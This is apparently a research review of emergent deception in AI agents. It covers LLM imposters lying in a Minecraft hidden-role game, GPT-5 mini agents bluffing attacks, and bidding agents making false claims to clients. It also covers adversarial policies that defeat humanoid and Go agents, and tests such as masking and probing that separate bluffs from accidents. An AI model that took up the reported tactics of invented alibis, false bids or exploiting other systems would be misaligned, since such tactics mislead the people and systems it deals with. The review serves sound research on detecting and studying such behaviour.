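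Two of the researchers separately read the logs of 48 matches to count deceptive acts. One identified 23 kinds of deception and the other 28, and they merged these into a list of 23, 11 bodily and 12 verbal. An outsider who had not seen the list then labelled five matches using their own categories. Eight of the 23 kinds were the same as the outsider's categories, and another 11 overlapped partly with one or fell within a broader one. The remaining four had no counterpart and were rare.

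A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, did the rest of the labelling. Ahn and colleagues checked this automated judge with Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two humans reached 0.79 with each other, and the judge reached 0.71 with the humans.

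These figures are weaker evidence about intentions than they seem. The logs include a private line for each imposter that states the purpose of many of its actions. When an imposter stalked, killed, fled or wandered, the software filled in this line from a template, whichever model was playing. A judge that reads "I am stalking" in the log can label the act as stalking without inferring anything. The agreement shows that the judge and people read the logs in much the same way, but neither could see what the model was trying to achieve.

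### How much did the designers tell the imposters to do?

Ahn and colleagues first ran 192 matches with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3.6-27B, each playing both sides. They varied four parts of the imposters' harness, the software that connects a model to its body: memory, planning, reflection after meetings, and prompt style. Each part had two settings, which gives 16 combinations.

The tactical prompt for meetings described the imposter as "a skilled liar" and explained six tactics, several with examples. For instance, it recommended naming a specific place and task as an alibi, and turning any accusation back on the accuser. The minimal prompt gave the rules, the rooms and the player's role, and stated that the imposter must not be discovered.

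Imposters with the minimal prompt won 47 of 96 matches, and those with the tactical prompt won 40 of 96. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 31% of the time. Qwen3.6-27B won more often with the minimal prompt, while GPT-4.1 mini did about equally well with both. Two further models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, won 10 or 11 percentage points more often with the tactical prompt. The tactical prompt's advice on how to lie therefore had no consistent effect, perhaps because the models had already learned the tactics.

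It would be natural to conclude that any deception under the minimal prompt was the model's own idea, and Ahn and colleagues do say this. But the minimal setting did not remove all the tactical advice. It cut the advice on moving around, speaking and voting, and it replaced a list of priorities in the planner's prompt, such as reporting one's own kill, with a single line telling the imposter to choose based on the situation. Other instructions stayed in place under both settings:

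- The planner, which chose the imposter's next activity, had a prompt that called faking tasks "a core blending tactic", and the designers supplied the locations of the task stations for this purpose.
- When an imposter came across a body, its prompt pointed out that reporting it could deflect suspicion, and that it could also walk away and let someone else find it.
- Before every attack, the harness turned the imposter round to look for witnesses, then turned it back to look for its target. The attack went ahead only if nobody was behind it.

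So the comparison is between a lot of tactical instruction and somewhat less, not between instruction and none.

This also affects the study's main conclusion, that bodily deception contributes more to winning than verbal deception. Over the 192 matches, four bodily acts correlated with winning in every condition: killing after a check for witnesses (0.43), fleeing after a kill (0.41), leaving a body unreported (0.27) and stalking a victim (0.21). The harness or its prompts provided for all four. The first two are also almost bound to correlate with winning. Two imposters must eliminate four of the six crewmates to stop being outnumbered, so a count of careful kills is close to a measure of progress towards victory.

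The lies told in meetings are better evidence of the models' own tendencies. In a second experiment with 1,152 matches, every imposter used the minimal prompt, which gave no advice on what to say, and they still lied. In the matches that the judge labelled, false statements such as invented alibis and accusations accounted for 29% to 51% of deceptive acts, depending on the model. Imposters accused innocent players about seven times per match, whether their model was among the best or the worst at winning.

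Nobody trained these models to play the imposter, so they did not learn to lie from the game. The situation strongly prompted them to lie, because they were told that they were playing a game about hidden roles, that they were "the IMPOSTER" and that they must not be discovered. Ahn and colleagues caution that these findings about deception within a game may not carry over to open-ended interactions with people.

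With reflection switched on, an imposter reviewed each meeting afterwards and could save a lesson for later in the match, such as how another player had escaped suspicion. Imposters that did this won 48 of 96 matches, compared with 39 of 96 for those that did not. Imposters that planned several steps ahead did better by the same margin. Those with a simple memory of recent events won 47 matches, compared with 40 for those with a more elaborate record of beliefs about each player. None of these differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. Luck alone would produce a lead as large as the top two 9.6% of the time, and Ahn and colleagues had chosen a looser threshold of 10% in advance. Any learning beyond the elicited tactics was therefore small or absent.

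### Which models made the best imposters?

The second experiment compared twelve models. Each model played imposter against crewmates run by each of the twelve, including itself, with two matches per pairing under each of four harness settings, for 96 matches as imposter. Ahn and colleagues then had the judge label all the imposter matches of the three best and three worst models.

| Model | Matches won as imposter | Acts that imitate a crewmate | False statements |
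|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8% | 39.7% | 29.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.7% | 25.3% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 65.6% | 38.4% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.9% | 14.5% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.5% | 25.8% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 36.5% | 29.2% | 34.7% |

The last two columns give shares of each model's deceptive acts. Ahn and colleagues see two routes to victory. The two strong Gemini models imitated ordinary crewmates, and Kimi K2.5 relied on false statements. But Qwen3.5-9B used almost the same mixture of tactics as Kimi and won little more than half as often, so the choice of tactics evidently matters less than how well a model carries them out.

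The most striking difference was in how often the models faked tasks. The top three faked an average of 12.64 tasks per match, while the bottom three faked 1.91 and wandered aimlessly more. Across the six models, the correlation between faking tasks and winning was 0.72.

With six models, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Picking only the best and worst models also tends to make correlations look stronger. Ahn and colleagues use these figures for comparison, not as statistical proof.

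In the first 192 matches, imposters also faked about 11 tasks per match, but those that faked more did not win more often (correlation −0.07). Both results can be true, because a more capable model may be better both at hunting crewmates and at following the planner's advice to fake tasks. Faked tasks would then be more common among winning models without helping any particular imposter to win. Models that won often as imposters also tended to win as crewmates, who have nothing to fake (correlation 0.71), which supports this explanation. Even if faking a task does help, it may be as much good play as deception.

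### Why meetings rarely decided the game

The crewmates won 105 of the 192 matches in the first experiment, 98 by finishing their tasks and only seven by voting out both imposters. With GPT-4.1 mini, they never won by voting.

Either the imposters lied very well or the crewmates were poor detectives, and it's impossible to tell which from the voting record alone. Either way, most matches became a race between killing and finishing tasks. This probably explains part of the gap between bodily and verbal deception, since lies in a meeting matter little when votes seldom end the match. Lies could still help the imposters when the crewmates ejected one of their own.

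The two imposters also worked together. Over the 192 matches, the judge counted 811 statements in which one backed up the other and 374 cases of coordinated movement, such as following the same victim. It also found 92 cases in which an imposter accused its partner in a meeting, and one planned sacrifice of a partner. The two win or lose together, so they are a team rather than a coalition, and sacrificing a partner can help the team. The imposters used force, but the study did not look for threats, and intimidation is not among its 23 kinds of deception.

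### What happened when the imposters had to rely on their eyes

In all the matches described so far, each player received a list of the others' positions. The list included players behind walls and out of view, and it kept the last known position of anyone who moved out of range. Ahn and colleagues added the list because the game collapsed without it.

Imposters restricted to first-person vision made no kills in ten matches. Win rates fell from 40% to zero for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40% to 20% for Qwen3.6-27B, whose one win came when time ran out. These imposters usually had no target in view. When they found one, it often walked round a corner before they reached it, and they had no record of where it had been. With no bodies to report, meetings also became rarer. GPT-4.1 mini's matches had none, so its imposters had no chance to lie.

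The list could not replace sight either. In five further matches with GPT-4.1 mini, imposters with the full list but no cameras averaged 0.2 kills per match, compared with 3.0 when they had both, because they could not reliably check for targets and witnesses. When they had cameras but the list reached only 36 blocks (about 36 metres in the game), they averaged 2.0 kills and won no matches.

The models could therefore decide whom to stalk and what to say, but they couldn't keep track of where other bodies were. Robots in a warehouse might not have this weakness, because ceiling cameras or a shared map could supply the same list. Newer models may not have it either. The test involved only two fairly small models, one released in April 2025.

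### Announced attacks that never came

Studies in less physical settings give a better idea of how readily language models lie when they are free to be honest. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) uses an abstract game in which 20 agents, all running on GPT-5 mini, manage industry and armies for up to 40 turns. Each agent has about five neighbours and can attack any that has a smaller army to take some of its industry. Industry and armies use up a shared biosphere, and if it runs out, everyone loses.

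The agents could announce whether they would attack on the next turn, and whom. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did. Among agents without explicit permission to lie, 44% of announcements did not match the next action, compared with 65% among agents that had permission.

| What the agent did | Without permission | With permission |
|---|---|---|
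| Announced an attack but made none (bluff) | about 26% | about 30% |
| Announced one target but attacked another (diversion) | 17% | 34% |
| Promised peace but attacked (backstab) | 2% or less | 2% or less |

The figures for bluffs are what remains of the totals after the other two kinds.

These mismatches are not necessarily all lies. Suppose agent A announces an attack on B, and B responds by building a larger army. If A then calls off the attack, it has been deterred, but the study counts this as a bluff. The agents could see their neighbours' forces at the start of each turn, so they often had reason to change their plans. Calling a mismatch a lie requires knowing what the agent intended when it made the announcement, and Bhandary and colleagues deliberately looked only at behaviour.

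Changes of plan cannot easily explain the effect of permission, though. Agents had reasons to change their minds with or without permission to lie, yet adding that permission to the prompt doubled the share of diversions. At least some of those diversions were therefore probably intended from the start. This fits elicited behaviour, because only the wording of the prompt changed while the rules and rewards stayed the same.

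Bhandary and colleagues suggest that agents avoided backstabbing because they feared retaliation, a fear they may have learned from human text. A simpler possibility is that few agents promised peace, so there were few promises to break. That would also make the percentages low, because they are calculated from all announcements.

A bluffed attack would count as intimidation if it made the neighbour give something up, but the study does not report how threatened neighbours responded. Announcements did not reduce the fighting overall, as there were 334 attacks per run with them and 303 without. The biosphere collapsed in fewer runs with announcements (7% instead of 40%), but fewer agents survived to the end (35% instead of 65%).

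When agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been, they broke even fewer promises of peace, but the overall rate of mismatches hardly changed. A reputation for dishonesty evidently did little to discourage bluffs and diversions in this game.

*Conscientia* (Sinha and colleagues, 2026) is slightly closer to a physical setting. According to Ahn and colleagues, it places language-model agents on a graph of New York City routes, where adversaries try to persuade them. The agents have locations, but Ahn and colleagues classify the deception as purely verbal, so the study cannot show whether a model would mislead others by how it moves.

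### Do language models learn to lie by competing?

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether competition makes language models more deceptive. Two agents bid for a contract by writing to a client, another language model, which picks a winner from their statements alone. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. An honest bidder has to admit that it cannot meet the terms. An auditor, also a language model, compares each statement with the bidder's true abilities.

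Ying and colleagues tested six models on single bids, with no exchange between the bidders and no instructions about honesty. Each model made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of its bids. When the models were explicitly allowed to deceive, the range rose only to between 90% and 98%. These agents had no experience of the competition to learn from, so this is some of the clearest evidence that such tactics are elicited rather than learned through competition.

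Next, the agents played five rounds, reflected on what had happened and rewrote their own instructions. When the agents had no permission to deceive, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% and Qwen3-Max's from 8% to 44%. The share of sessions with a false claim was already high and rose much less, from 94% to 98% for GPT-5 and from 88% to 94% for Qwen3-Max. The agents seem to have learned mainly how to win, and perhaps which lies impress the client.

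Ying and colleagues conclude that deception arises as an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In biology, this means that once most of a population uses the strategy, a few individuals who behave differently cannot displace it. Testing this conclusion would require many rounds of competition in a population that mixes honest and deceptive agents. In this study, each agent rewrote its instructions only once, because Ying and colleagues wanted to isolate the immediate effect of one session.

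Some of the measurements are also hard to interpret. Before the rewriting, no model won more than 12% of its single bids, whether it bid first or second, although the client was supposed to choose one of the two bidders. The starting point for the large gains is therefore unclear. Each single bid is one turn, so the share of turns that contain a falsehood should equal the share of bids that contain one, but Ying and colleagues report 52% and 88% for Qwen3-Max.

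In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues steered the rewriting by telling some agents to use deception if it helped them win, and others not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation. Agents could win under either instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every bid after being told to be honest. But the deceptive strategies carried over better to new scenarios. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen3-Max won all of its bids with a deceptive strategy and 67% with an honest one. This is unsurprising when the client can't check claims, because a bidder can promise to meet every requirement of any contract.

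The advice to be honest may not have made the agents honest. Gemini and Kimi K2 made between 5.3 and 5.4 false claims per session after receiving the advice, and about 3.7 after rewriting their instructions without it. Ying and colleagues interpret the difference as the extra rhetoric an honest bidder needs, but they define the measure as a count of false claims. The agents in this test also still had permission to deceive, so their instructions contradicted each other.

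## How can one tell a learned bluff from an accident or plain skill?

A robot may win the dock because its rival fell for a bluff, was slower, or turned away due to a faulty sensor. A recording doesn't show which of these happened, so researchers have to change one thing and run the contest again. Four kinds of change are useful, though no study of embodied agents seems to have tried all four on the same tactic.

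### Four tests

Take the robot A whose charging connector is broken. It parks in front of the dock with its charging arm out, and B leaves.

Masking hides the behaviour from the opponent. If B leaves when A extends its arm, researchers can alter B's camera image so that the arm looks folded, and change nothing else. If B then stays, the sight of the arm was driving it away. If B still leaves, A may have been standing in its way. Masking doesn't explain why A extended its arm, and the cause could be a faulty motor.

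Researchers can test for a learned bluff by retraining the agents with the payoff from misleading removed. For instance, they can train agent A among rivals that cannot see its arm and check whether A still learns to extend it. Mitri and colleagues came close to this with their foraging robots, which revealed more about the food when no rival could see their lights. For the boxing humanoids, Yin and colleagues already have a suitable control, a policy that practised only on a passive "sandbag" and so had nobody to mislead. If its punches stop short as often as those of the policy trained by self-play, the short punches are probably not feints. Training is partly random, so the comparison needs many runs both with and without the payoff.

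Swapping opponents shows whether the effect depends on what the opponent has learned. A's extended arm should fool a rival that has mostly seen the gesture from robots about to charge. It shouldn't fool a rival that has met many robots with broken connectors, or a newcomer that hasn't learned what an extended arm means. If A were merely in the way, it would stop all three.

*HoloBoxing* (2026) shows one way to organise such swaps. Six frozen policies, which no longer learn, meet in the same simulated arena, and every pair fights ten bouts. One of the six comes from Yin and colleagues. Ten bouts are too few to test a tactic, though, because a policy that wins seven of them could have a true win rate between about 35% and 93%.

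Researchers can probe A's network by recording its activations, the numbers it computes between observation and action, and training a small second model, the probe, to predict from them what B will do next. The probe has to do better than one given only A's raw observations, because otherwise it may be working out the prediction from information about those observations in the activations. Researchers then have to disrupt the prediction inside A's network and check that A stops extending its arm, because a network can contain information it doesn't use.

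According to Ahn and colleagues, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used probes to detect deception by language models playing a text-only version of Among Us. Looking for a policy's prediction of its opponent's reaction is a different task, but the method is similar. If a probe found no such prediction, the policy could still be bluffing in the functional sense, which doesn't require it to represent its opponent's beliefs.

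### Humanoids that win by lying down

The clearest masking result comes from a physics simulation in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). Gleave, Dennis and colleagues took simulated agents that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play and used them as "victims", with no further training. They trained a new opponent, the adversary, against each victim and rewarded it only for winning. The adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victims had. It could not tamper with the victim's network or sensors, so it could change what the victim observed only by moving its own body.

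| Task | How the adversary wins | What the adversary did |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | The runner fails to reach the finish line | Lay on the ground in contorted positions and won 86% of games |
| Kick and Defend | The kicker fails to score | Never stood up, but beat the typical victim more often than trained goalkeepers did |
| Sumo, humanoids | The victim falls first | Knelt in the centre; one victim fell in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it |
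| Sumo, four-legged "ants" | The victim falls first | Did poorly |

In You Shall Not Pass, an ordinary trained blocker won only 47% of games. Kneeling worked less well against the other two sumo victims, winning 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents won. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the ants were harder to beat because the victim observes fewer numbers from an ant's joints (15, compared with 24 for a humanoid). The two bodies also differ in other ways, such as the ant's four legs, which make it harder to topple.

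To find out how the blocker on the ground was winning, Gleave and colleagues masked the runner's view of it, so that the runner always observed the blocker in a typical starting position, whatever the blocker did. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| | Runner sees the blocker | Blocker masked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Hiding an ordinary blocker from the runner raises the blocker's win rate by 31 percentage points, because the runner can't see it and runs into it. Hiding the adversary lowers its win rate by 85 points. The adversary therefore won almost entirely because of what the runner saw, and it was no good at blocking.

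Strange behavior alone does not explain the result, because opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. They won 30–50% in Kick and Defend, so the victims' weakness in that game was partly general.

Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. But new adversaries trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the original had, by lying down so that the runner tripped over them. Masking would presumably not prevent this, because a runner can trip over a body it doesn't see. The same reward had led the original adversary to adopt a posture that disrupted the runner when the runner saw it.

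These results also show that a single skill rating can mislead when many policies compete. The matchups form a cycle in which the adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, the ordinary blocker beats the masked runner, and the masked runner beats the adversary. *HoloBoxing* ranks its six boxers by Elo, a rating system from chess, but no such ranking can represent a cycle. Anyone who tests policies by swapping opponents therefore needs the result of every pairing.

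### Is confusing a network the same as deceiving it?

The runner with accurate information about the adversary's joints lost to the adversary, while the masked runner, which had false information about them, won. This is odd for deception, which normally works by making someone act as if something false were true.

In this case it is hard to say what false belief the runner holds. If B leaves the dock because A's arm is out, B does what would be sensible if A were about to charge. But falling over isn't a sensible response to any position of the blocker. The functional definition of deception in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) requires the receiver's action to be a rational response to what it believes. By that standard, the blocker on the ground did not deceive the runner, and what it did was closer to interfering with the runner's perception.

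The activations of the victims' networks support this reading. Gleave and colleagues built a statistical model of a victim's activations during games against an ordinary opponent. Under this model, the activations were least likely when the victim faced the adversary, slightly less likely than when it faced an opponent that moved at random. The adversary had apparently pushed the network into states that training had not prepared it for.

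The kneeling sumo wrestler is a harder case. Charging makes sense against a standing opponent, so perhaps the victim charged as if the adversary were standing. Researchers could check by showing the victim the observation of a standing opponent. If it charges and falls in the same way, it is reasonable to say that it mistook the kneeling opponent for a standing one. If it behaves differently, the posture only confused it.

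### What later work found

The humanoid victims were not very capable, so stronger agents might not have shared their weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tested this on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Adversaries trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo beat it in over 97% of games, yet human amateurs beat the adversaries easily.

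Many of these adversaries exploit groups of stones that form a ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suggest that KataGo's learned method for judging whether a group is in danger fails badly on rings. A program that neglects a ring because it rates the ring as safe is responding to something false, so this is closer to functional deception than the runner's fall is. But the adversary hides nothing, because both players see the whole board, and Go involves no bodies. Tseng and colleagues also found that training KataGo against known attacks did not stop new ones. After nine rounds of such training, a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program won 81% of games against it.

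Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the attack to bystanders, agents that take no part in the victims' task. They report that trained bystanders reduced the victims' win rates by 87–96% on four maps of the video game StarCraft II, by 80% in a simulated motorway scenario and by 40% at a simulated intersection. The designers rewarded the bystanders for damaging and delaying the victims, so the harm is not emergent. The win rates also don't show whether the bystanders confused the victims or only obstructed them, as a car does when it slows down in front of another.

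*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar weakness in the fighting game Street Fighter. Policies trained with several competitive methods each faced an "exploiter", a PPO agent trained against a frozen copy of that policy. Every exploiter learned to win more than half its fights. Against the policy trained with one widely used method, the exploiter won 96% of fights from one side of the screen and 91% from the other. Again, the exploiters may have found confusing movements or may have learned to fight better, and masking would help to tell which.

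### A drone that blocks and an imposter that fakes a task

Accident or plain skill could explain why the drone flew wide at a gate, forcing its rival into the frame, and why the Minecraft imposter stands at a task station. The table shows how the four tests might apply to each case.

| Test | Drone that flies wide | Imposter that fakes a task |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Show the trailing drone a leader on its usual line | Show crewmates the same imposter walking past the station |
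| Retraining | Train drones that see one another but pass through one another | Keep the model, but tell everyone who the imposters are |
| Swapping opponents | Race it against drones that never learned to avoid others | Use crewmates trained to spot imposters |
| Probing | Look for a prediction of the rival's line | Look for a prediction of what witnesses will conclude |

If the drone is really blocking, masking will not help its rival, which will fly into the leader instead of the frame. The retraining test is more informative because drones that pass through one another gain nothing by blocking but still have a reason to fly fast. If they fly just as wide, speed is the likely cause. Swapping opponents could distinguish blocking from intimidation, since a drone that never learned to avoid others will not give way to a threat.

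Testing the block would require the positions of both drones on many approaches. Suppose a blocking leader moves towards its rival's side 60% of the time, and a leader that ignores its rival does so 50% of the time. Researchers would need about 200 approaches to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

An imposter that fakes a task misleads the crewmates only if this lowers their suspicion or changes their votes. The published correlations relate the number of faked tasks to winning, but don't measure whether anyone saw the imposter and trusted it more. The software that Ahn and colleagues built already stores each player's suspicion of every other player as a score from 0 to 1. The score rises by 0.1 when a crewmate flags someone as suspicious after looking around, and by 0.15 when it accuses someone in a meeting. Researchers could compare a crewmate's suspicion of an imposter after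 seeing it at a task station with its suspicion after seeing the same imposter wandering.

Retraining has no exact equivalent here because the models never trained on the game. Making the roles public would come closest. If an imposter still visits task stations when everybody knows its role, it is following a habit or its prompt, which recommends faking tasks. The swap could use the crewmate model that Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned to detect imposters better. Outside researchers can probe Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights are public, but not GPT-4.1 mini.

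### How far can one trust the labels?

Most studies of tactics skip such tests and rely on someone who watches or reads a record and labels what happened. Ahn and colleagues checked this labelling more carefully than most, and their figures roughly indicate how well it works.

To see what the human labellers' kappa of 0.79 means, suppose there are 1,000 occasions on which a certain deceptive act might have happened, and each labeller marks 50. If 40 of those marks coincide, the two agree on 98% of occasions, but two people marking at random would agree on 90.5%. Kappa is then

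(0.98 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.79

So even with good agreement, one mark in five can have no match. At the automated judge's 0.71, about 36 of the 50 marks would match.

Other language models did worse as judges, and some did much worse when the players ran on a different model.

| Labeller | Kappa with a human, GPT-4.1 mini playing | Kappa with a human, Qwen3.6-27B playing |
|---|---|---|
| Second human | 0.79 | 0.83 |
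| Qwen3.6-27B (the judge used) | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The right-hand column comes from only two matches, so the exact values mean little, but they suggest that a judge checked on one model's behaviour needs to be checked again on another's. The judge did no better on matches played by its own model, which is some evidence against favouritism.

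The human baseline has weaknesses too. Both labellers were main developers of the game environment, chosen because outsiders would not know its mechanics well enough. The first recorded an average of 63 deceptive acts per match and the second 94, partly because the second divided acts more finely. Ahn and colleagues say the second labeller's annotations were available for only ten matches, but elsewhere describe the agreement between the labellers as covering all 48.

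A more serious problem is that the judge knew the roles and was told to label only imposters. One of its categories is "blend-in wandering", movement that does not pursue a victim. Crewmates also wander, and they sometimes accuse innocent players. Without labels for crewmates, we can't tell how much of this behaviour is specific to imposters. A fairer test would remove the roles and the private statements of purpose from the logs, have the judge label all eight players, and see whether imposters still stand out. Ahn and colleagues caution that efficient movement and even faked tasks may reflect good play. They consider false alibis and invented testimony more direct evidence, because these are meant to influence what other players believe.

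### The same dispute about baboons

Whiten and Byrne met this difficulty when they collected field researchers' reports of tactical deception in primates. In one well-known case, a young baboon screamed while an adult female was digging up food. His mother chased the female away, and he ate the food. He may have meant to mislead his mother, but he may also have been frightened, or have learned from an earlier accident that screaming near an adult with food tends to get him food. Critics objected that no number of anecdotes could distinguish between these possibilities.

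Ahn and colleagues sort their 23 kinds of deception partly by Whiten and Byrne's categories, which include concealment, distraction and creating a false image. These categories describe how a known deception works, but they can't establish that a behavior is deceptive. An observer who labels it "concealment" when an imposter walks away from a body is assuming the purpose they are trying to prove.

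With simulated agents, researchers can remove the onlooker and repeat the scene thousands of times, whereas a field researcher could not replay the baboon's scream with the mother absent. Robot researchers therefore have much less excuse than primatologists had for basing a claim on an anecdote.

### Are words like "bluff" too human?

A sceptic can go further and reject the vocabulary altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott made the related complaint that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and then took the names as evidence of what the programs did. He recommended meaningless labels until someone had shown that a descriptive name was accurate. One could make the same complaint about the ready-made "I am stalking" lines in the Minecraft logs.

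Readers may also expect human abilities from a policy when its behavior is described with a word like "bluff". A person who bluffs at poker knows what a bluff is and could try one elsewhere, but a policy that extends its arm at a dock may have learned nothing that applies to a doorway. The humanoid adversary was lying on the floor, yet someone who saw only its win rates could imagine a cunning opponent.

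The functional definition of deception requires less than the sceptic supposes, because it doesn't include an intention to deceive. Chen, Fang and colleagues ask whether the signaller stands to gain from the receiver's action, whether that action is rational given the receiver's belief, and whether that belief differs from the signaller's own. The last condition does require the signaller to have a belief, but the behavioural test of Ward and co-authors can be used to attribute one. If A never tries to plug in its broken connector, it acts as though it had observed that the connector doesn't work, and the test counts this as believing it.

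Harm does not depend on intention, or on whether the behavior is called deception. Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent lowered its teammates' scores with false messages, whether or not it meant to mislead them. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner fell over even though neither agent held an identifiable false belief.

The sceptic is right about labels that rest only on how a movement looks. "Flew wide" is a better description than "blocked" until researchers have varied the rival's position, and "stood at a task station" is better than "feigned innocence" until they have measured the witnesses' suspicion. Once masking and retraining have shown that a display works by misleading a rival, and that training produced it for that reason, "bluff" is accurate. Finding out whether the same robot would also bluff at a doorway requires a separate test there.

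## What are the dangers when such strategies arise unintended, and which countermeasures have been tested?

Learned tactics could harm people if a robot misleads or pressures someone nearby, if a tactic learned against machines carries over to people, or if a group of machines coordinates in a way its operators did not foresee. There seems to be no published case of a robot injuring anyone through a learned bluff, threat or coalition, so the evidence for concern comes from races, simulations and software agents without bodies. Racing has also provided the best test of a countermeasure, because designers had to stop learned drivers from ramming human opponents without making them drive too cautiously to compete.

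### Robots that mislead or pressure people

A robot can deceive someone without intending to. In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) focus on the person deceived instead of the deceiver, and argue that robot deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. Their notion of deception is even broader than functional deception, because the robot doesn't have to gain anything.

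The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), divides robot deception into three kinds by what the false signal is about. In "external state deception", a robot misleads someone about the world, as when robot A falsely tells a night porter that the charging dock is out of order. In "superficial state deception", it suggests an ability it lacks, as when robot A holds out its charging arm although the connector is broken. In "hidden state deception", it conceals an ability it has. Danaher's example is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording.

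Danaher thinks that suggesting an ability one lacks is usually not deception. His argument is mainly about feelings. Nobody can inspect another being's inner states, so consistent behaviour is the best evidence of affection or concern, and a robot that consistently acts as if it cares gives people good reason to treat it as caring. The argument is less persuasive for strength or intent at a dock, because an engineer can measure a worn motor.

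He does allow that a signal is deceptive when the robot's other behaviour contradicts it. This is true of a robot that charges at people but brakes whenever someone stands firm. But people who always step aside never see it brake, so they don't see the evidence that it is bluffing.

Danaher worries more about hidden abilities, and he calls their use against a robot's own user a betrayal. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who contrasts "thick" relations such as friendship and family, which carry special duties of loyalty, with "thin" ones such as buying and selling. Danaher argues that a companion or care robot can enter a thick relation with its user, while a self-driving car or a coffee-making robot may never enter one. The duty of loyalty would therefore protect a patient from her own care robot but would not cover a stranger whom the same robot crowds aside in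 the corridor.

A robot's loyalty to its user could encourage it to deceive others. Danaher expects people to sometimes want their robots to mislead outsiders on their behalf, as a father might cover for his son. If manufacturers met that demand, robots would have a reason to deceive each other's owners.

Danaher also recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. He is mainly concerned with companies that hide their own aims behind a friendly machine. The answer is less clear for an emergent tactic, because the manufacturer chose the reward but may never have wanted or noticed the tactic. He mentions that a sophisticated robot might learn deceptive goals while pursuing another goal, but gives no example.

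The closest thing to an observed case of pressure on people is the self-driving car of Sadigh and colleagues, which merged in front of drivers because it predicted that they would brake. Its designers planned this influence. A car that learned to do the same by trial and error would be a better example of the danger, but nobody seems to have reported one on a public road.

### Tactics that carry over from machines to people

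A habit that is harmless among copies of one policy can be dangerous around people. Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's racing agent for the PlayStation game *Gran Turismo Sport*, is one example. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain why they did not train it only against copies of itself. A copy brakes for a corner at the last sensible moment, but a human may brake earlier. An agent that has learned to expect late braking can then run into the car in front.

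Suppose two cars travel at the same speed, 10 metres apart, and the front car brakes half a second before the rear one. If both slow by 15 metres per second every second, the gap shrinks at 7.5 metres per second once both are braking, and the cars collide about 1.1 seconds after the rear car starts to brake. The collision happens even though nobody rewarded the rear car for ramming, and it would not have happened if both cars had been driven by copies of the same agent.

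Wurman and colleagues dealt with this by adding other opponents to the training, including the game's slower built-in drivers. Training against varied opponents also made Geles and colleagues' racing drones safer.

Those drones had trained only against artificial opponents before they raced the champion pilot Marvin Schaepper. They touched his drone only once, but he crashed far more often when racing them than when flying alone, mostly while trying to catch up.

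His lap times support that account. His best first lap took 6.63 seconds alone and 6.06 seconds against a single drone, but he crashed more against opponents. His best finishing time against three drones was 25.8 seconds, compared with 17.1 seconds alone.

Geles and colleagues conclude that training with varied artificial agents leads to safer interaction with humans. Their evidence is mainly that the drones themselves rarely crashed. Schaepper raced only against this one policy, so the races can't show whether he would have crashed more or less against drones trained differently. A company that counted only contacts between its machines and people could likewise overlook accidents that its machines provoked.

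Racing also encourages risk-taking in a way that warehouse work does not, and Schaepper lost only a drone. But a worker on a quota who shares an aisle with faster robots may feel similar pressure to take risks. Geles and colleagues suggest adding models of human behaviour to the pool of training opponents, which might help if the reward also included outcomes for the human.

### Groups that fail or succeed together

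*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can go wrong. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate (miscoordination). Agents with partly different goals may reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any (conflict). Agents that ought to compete may cooperate instead (collusion).

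The tactics at the dock only partly fit these categories. A shoving match is a conflict, because the robots could have reached the same result without the damage. A successful bluff only moves the dock's value from one robot to the other, so it isn't a conflict. Hammond and colleagues list deception under information asymmetries, one of seven factors that make failures more likely. Two robots that shut out a third are colluding only if the operator wanted all three to compete.

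Miscoordination is expected to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because both arise from the agents' own goals.

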